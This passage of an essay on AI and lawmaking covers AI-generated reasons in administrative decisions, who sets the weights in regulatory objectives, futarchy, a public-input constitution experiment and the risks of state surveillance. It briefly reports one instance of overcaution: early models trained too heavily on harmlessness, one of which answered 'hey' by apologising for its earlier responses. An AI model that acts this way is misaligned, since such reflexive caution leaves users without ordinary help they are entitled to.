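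Another reply is that officials' reasons may be rationalisations. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend a version of this reply called the universal inscrutability argument. Nobody can inspect the workings of an official's brain, and people often invent explanations for their behaviour afterwards. Slosser and Olsen argue that the law therefore requires reasons that justify the institution's decision, whatever the official was thinking, and that an AI system can produce such reasons. Their opponents, Sarid and Ben-Zvi, reply that administrative law requires the reasons an official actually considered, and that officials can be questioned about them.

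Slosser and Olsen are right that a court can't read minds, but reasons also commit an agency in later cases. If the agency says that the lender failed because it phoned too late, a similar lender that phones sooner should do better. If an official's next decision contradicts the reason she gave, a lawyer can cite that reason against her. An AI could write an excellent justification for a score of 0.48 that has no connection with how the model will score the next lender. The agency can check for this by changing the date of the phone calls and rerunning the model, an experiment it can't perform on an official. An AI's explanation meets the demand for reasons if it passes such tests and the agency adopts it when making the decision.

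Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* points out that procedures and appeals exist partly because human decision-makers are fallible. If models are as opaque as people, their decisions need at least as much review, including appeals.

In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) propose using AI to give better reasons for the rules themselves. They concede that when a single large model gives reasons for a decision, nobody can tell whether those reasons determined it. They would instead build a separate model of each affected group's preferences and combine the models by a published method. A human regulator would receive the resulting recommendation and might have to publicly explain any departure from it.

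Their example is where to put several polluting power plants among ten equal neighbourhoods. Putting every plant in one neighbourhood would cause 100 points of harm there, while spreading them out would cause 8 points in each. In a majority vote, the other nine neighbourhoods would outvote the one facing all the plants. If votes counted in proportion to what each neighbourhood stood to lose, that neighbourhood would have 92 votes against the others' combined 72, and the plants would be spread out. Anyone could see which method the regulator had used and what the result would have been under the other.

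This gives people reasons for the rule itself. It would also help them contest the rule, because a group could check whether the system had recorded its preferences correctly. A person still answers for the decision, but only because the regulator keeps the final say. Hofweber and colleagues say that nobody has yet built such a system for regulation, and the models of each group could be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The system also wouldn't help the lender much with its own penalty, because it could show why the agency chose a cut-off of 0.50 but not why the lender scored 0.48.

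## Democratic legitimacy: who chooses the objective

Suppose a city is choosing between two policies for delivery robots. Policy A keeps the robots slow, which leads to 10 deaths and 1 million hours of delivery delays a year. Policy B lets them go faster, which leads to 14 deaths and 0.4 million hours. Policy A saves four lives a year but adds 600,000 hours of delay, so it is better only if a death counts for more than 150,000 hours of delay.

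Engineers could measure all four figures perfectly and still not know which policy to adopt. One resident might prefer A because 150,000 hours is about 17 years, and a person who dies with 40 years left loses more than that. Another might reject this comparison because the pedestrians who die are not the customers who wait. Whoever sets the weight of a death against waiting time makes the law, even if a legislature passed the statute and a machine does everything else.

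### Whose objective the machine serves

The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025) that AI is usually controversial because people disagree with its objective, and much less often because it fails to achieve that objective. For example, an employer's software might screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, and better training would only make it do this more accurately.

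In practice, Kasy says, the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy choose the objective. He doubts that individual privacy rights can change this. A health insurer could learn to predict a disease using data from volunteers whose identities it fully protects, and then refuse to cover anyone likely to have it, including people who shared no data. He wants the people affected by a system to help choose its objective. They could use panels drawn at random, like juries, or "liquid democracy", in which each person either votes on an issue or delegates the vote to someone else.

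Kasy's argument counts against letting companies choose objectives, but it supports writing objectives down where the public can debate them. His remedy also requires first deciding who is affected. A panel drawn from the robots' customers would probably put a lower weight on deaths than one drawn from people who walk to work, so whoever decides who sits on the panel partly sets the weight.

Andrea Dean objects to the form of regulation as well. In the abstract that Legal Theory Blog published, she argues that judging AI by technical performance presents questions about values as technical ones and shifts regulatory power to industry. Bans on police use of facial recognition, one of her case studies, illustrate the danger. If opponents complain only that the software misidentifies people with dark skin, a company can answer them by fixing the errors. But measuring accuracy cannot settle whether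 police should be able to identify everyone at a protest.

Dean suggests basing regulation on durable principles and rights instead. She also proposes "AI independence", a design requirement that important systems should not rely on AI. She adapts it from voting, where a system is "software-independent" if an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots achieve this because officials can recount them. A benefits office could similarly keep enough staff and records to decide claims by hand. Her principles would still need weights when they conflicted, for example to decide how fast a robot may go given both a right to safety and a right to move freely.

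Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, support her claim about industry. They point out that the companies that make and sell AI help design the evaluations, which serve as marketing, tools of governance, and evidence for or against regulation. *Regulatory Markets* bases its case partly on the same worry about industry making public choices.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend a large private role, arguing that voluntary standards, written by consensus in a process open to many kinds of participant, are the most promising "second-best" option where practical constraints rule out ideal governance. An open process lets a pedestrians' group attend, but the group would also need engineers and the money to send them to meetings for years. Without public funding for such groups, the robot companies would still do most of the drafting.

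### Goals that conflict

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the goals of making AI safe, fair, accurate and private conflict with one another, and that the conflicts become more visible as a regulation becomes more concrete. Legislators often ask for all four as if they were compatible.

An agency can't check whether a programme disadvantages a racial group unless it knows people's race, but American privacy law tells agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. When President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess such disparities, 21 of 25 agencies said that problems with data got in the way. President Trump has since revoked the order.

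Even a single goal can include conflicting requirements. Suppose a lender tests two groups of 100 borrowers. In each group, the test correctly flags 80% of those who will default and wrongly flags 20% of those who will repay.

| Group | Will default | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Second | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

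The error rates are equal, which is one definition of fairness. Another is that a flag should mean the same chance of default in both groups, but here it means 80% in the first group and only 50% in the second. The lender therefore treats flagged people in the second group as riskier than they are. Computer scientists have proved that when groups default at different rates, no useful test that sometimes flags the wrong people can satisfy both definitions. A law that required only "fair" lending would leave the choice between them to whoever wrote the test.

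Guha and colleagues warn policymakers against handing such choices to private bodies on the assumption that the principles are neutral. A statute can demand incompatible things without anyone noticing, so their findings do not favour ordinary statutes over loss functions. A loss function would expose the conflict because its drafters would have to give each goal a number. This helps the public but can make the law harder to pass.

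### Agreement without a number

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes how people who disagree about fundamental values can still make law through "incompletely theorized agreements". Some people want to protect endangered species for the sake of nature and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same protection. Legislators can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave others to specify what it means. Sunstein says the creation of large American regulatory agencies often depended on this, with legislators agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable".

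Suppose 40 members of a 100-seat legislature would accept a weight of at most 100,000 hours per death, 35 would accept only 200,000 or more, and 25 would refuse to put any number on a death. All 100 would vote for a law requiring "reasonable safety", but no number would get more than 40 votes, so a law that had to contain a weight would not pass.

Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court. Breyer was asked why the Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishment. He said it couldn't do otherwise, because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". He suggested asking friends to rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves and seeing whether their lists matched.

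Yet the Commission did produce numbers, by drawing on what judges had done before, which is roughly how a reward model learns. Sunstein gives a speed limit of 60 miles an hour as an example of something people can accept without sharing a theory, so he doesn't rule out legislators agreeing on a number. His argument is a stronger objection to weights than to speed limits, because a weight also determines the outcome of cases the legislators haven't seen, so they can't tell what outcomes they are agreeing to.

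### The weights inside ordinary rules

Defenders of loss functions reply that rules also contain weights, but implicit ones. A city that adopts policy A has treated a death as worth more than 150,000 hours, whether or not any councillor calculated that figure.

The robot's loss at speed *v* is 60/*v* + *wv*², where *w* is the weight on danger. If a council chooses among whole-number speeds, 5 km/h is best when *w* is between about 0.18 and 0.33, and 6 km/h is best when *w* is between about 0.11 and 0.18. Councillors whose weights differ but fall within the second range can all vote for 6 km/h without settling their differences. The reply is therefore only partly right, because a rule usually implies a range of weights, and the width of that range helps make agreement possible.

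Some weights are already public. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for 2023 valued a prevented death at $13.2 million, and its analysts valued travel time at roughly $20 an hour. At those values, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 660,000 hours of travel time, which favours policy A. Officials chose both values without a vote in Congress. Conventional regulation can therefore also involve pricing a life, though this is no evidence that the public agrees with the price.

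Explicit weights also make waste easier to see. Suppose the city's robot rule causes 400,000 hours of delay for each death it prevents, while a stricter bus rule would cause 100,000 hours per death prevented. If the city loosened the robot rule enough to allow one more death and tightened the bus rule enough to prevent one, the number of deaths would stay the same and residents would save 300,000 hours. Some people would still object, because the two rules protect different people, but they could see that keeping the current rules means 300,000 more hours of delay.

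### Voting on values and betting on policies

If a legislature could agree on how to weight its goals, it might leave the means to others. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government based on this principle. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies would increase it. The measure would start from something like GDP and add factors such as health, leisure, inequality and the environment. A proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare.

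In the robot example, the council might define its score as hours of delay plus 200,000 for each death, so a lower score is better. Traders would then bet on next year's score in two markets, one for each policy. If the city adopted A, it would cancel and refund all bets on B. If informed traders put the score at 3.0 million under A and 3.2 million under B, A would become law. If someone then discovered that A would cause 12 deaths, they could profit by betting on a score of 3.4 million, and the city would switch to B even though no one's values had changed.

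Hanson argues that markets are good at this kind of forecasting. In his examples, racetrack odds beat the experts, and markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. Those bets were on events that would happen anyway, but traders in a policy market have to predict what a policy would cause, which is harder. If they expect the city to choose slow robots only after forecasts of an icy winter, their estimate for slow robots will include the extra injuries from ice, and the policy will look worse than it is.

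A company that would earn an extra $50 million under B could also distort the result, because it could afford to lose millions on trades that push prices in B's favour. Hanson expects other traders to profit by correcting the prices, but that requires enough traders with both money and knowledge of pavement injuries.

The proposal depends most on keeping values separate from beliefs about policies. As Klass observed of microdirectives, people often discover what they value by considering the means of achieving it. Hanson allows for this by having representatives manage the measure as well as define it. They would need to amend it often, and each amendment would reopen the political argument that the measure was supposed to settle. Replacing the traders with an AI forecaster would remove the problem of wealthy bettors, but people would still revise their values as they considered policies.

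### Asking the public to write the principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers recruited 1,002 adults representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because the task had confused participants in earlier trials. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

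Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements. Huang and colleagues then used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, and fail, although about 72% of all participants would be in favour.

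Under this scoring, a majority could not outvote the smaller group, so Caputo's description of the process as a kind of majority rule is too simple. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection. Whether a statement passes also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group supports would score 0.81 with two groups and pass, but 0.66 with four groups and fail. The cut-off had no democratic basis, because Huang and colleagues chose it to produce about as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained.

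The final document had 75 principles, according to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023). About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the company's version, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. No test directly measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

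The experiment shows that ordinary people can supply principles that work in training, but it is much weaker evidence that they can decide how much weight each should get. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists two statements that failed for lack of consensus. One said AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Because the process kept only what both groups supported, it discarded the trade-off that a loss function would have to contain.

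Anthropic's engineers ended up choosing an important weight themselves. Their first models were so overtrained on harmlessness that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. The engineers fixed this by reducing the loss weight on the harmlessness data, guided by human evaluations. Anthropic disclosed this and says the weighting mattered much more than it had expected. A legislature that voted on principles and left the training to a contractor could lose control of the result in the same way.

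The public's influence on products was modest. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* records that the company added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Most of their views agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept. An American agency also decides which public comments to accept, but a court can review its reasons.

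### Keeping lawmaking human

John Nay wants AI to learn from law but firmly opposes letting it make law. He would reserve legislation, agency rules, judicial opinions and enforcement for human institutions. His reason is partly practical. If AI wrote the statutes and opinions, later systems trained on law would learn from earlier systems' output, and the law would gradually stop being evidence of what people want.

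Nay's line would rule out an emissions standard that an algorithm keeps resetting but permit a charge whose weights the legislature had enacted, because calculating the amount owed makes no new law. Drafting is harder to classify. If an AI writes a 900-page bill and legislators have two days to read it, they may have decided very little of the law they vote for. Nay accepts that someone still has to work out where helping lawmakers ends and making law begins. A legislature could begin by requiring its members to vote separately on each weight and threshold in a machine-drafted bill, because these determine who gains and who loses.

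### A state too strong or too weak

Even weights chosen by a fair vote could endanger liberty if they made government too powerful. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all decision-making tasks, could push a country out of this corridor by making either the state or society too strong for the other to check.

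One direction leads to a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control everyone. A charge on measured harm would help to build such a state, because the city can't bill for every minute of delay without recording who was on the pavement. Automation also removes officials who might refuse an unjust order or quietly decline to enforce a bad law. The other direction leads to an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority because companies and other private groups use AI more effectively than it does. A legislature would be moving that way if it kept all its old procedures and firms could easily evade its rules.

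Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, meaningful human oversight, adaptable regulation, privacy-enhancing technology and new ways for citizens to take part. For the robots, cameras could count delays on the device and send the city only the total. This would reduce the risk of surveillance but make the count harder to audit. Their argument neither supports nor opposes machine-readable law in general, because the same charge could strengthen a state that is failing to control powerful companies or give too much power to one that already controls its citizens.

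### What better procedure could and couldn't fix

Industry influence and hidden choices result largely from faulty procedures. A legislature could require officials to publish every weight and the value at which the decision would change, so that the debate over the robots began with the figure of 150,000 hours. It could pay for pedestrians' groups to hire engineers, and require officials to answer publicly when they reject the advice of randomly chosen panels. Weights could also expire after a few years unless legislators renewed them.

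Better voting rules could resolve some deadlocks as well. If each member of the 100-seat legislature submitted a number and the law used the median, the weight would be 200,000 hours, with the 25 who refuse counted as above any figure. Members couldn't move the median further in their own direction by exaggerating, as they could with an average. But the 40 who favour a low weight might foresee the result and vote against using the median.

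The method also works less well with several weights at once. Suppose three equal blocs are choosing between P, Q and R, three packages of weights for deaths, delay and noise. The first bloc ranks them P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by two blocs to one, Q beats R, and R beats P, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. Announcing a fixed order in advance would stop anyone from choosing it to suit themselves, but the result would still depend on the order.

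Other objections would remain under any procedure. The 25 members who think it wrong to put a price on a death would still think so after a vote. A hard limit helps only partly, because the city could guarantee that the robots killed nobody only by banning them. A majority's approval also doesn't make a weight fair to a small group that keeps losing. If wheelchair users are 1% of residents, they need a right of passage that the majority can't trade for faster deliveries.

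The conflict with Sunstein's account of agreement also can't be removed entirely, because a law can't both state a weight and leave it unstated. Where legislators can agree only on "reasonable safety", the city can enact those words and let courts apply them to deaths and serious injuries, and charge by formula for minor delays whose price is less divisive.
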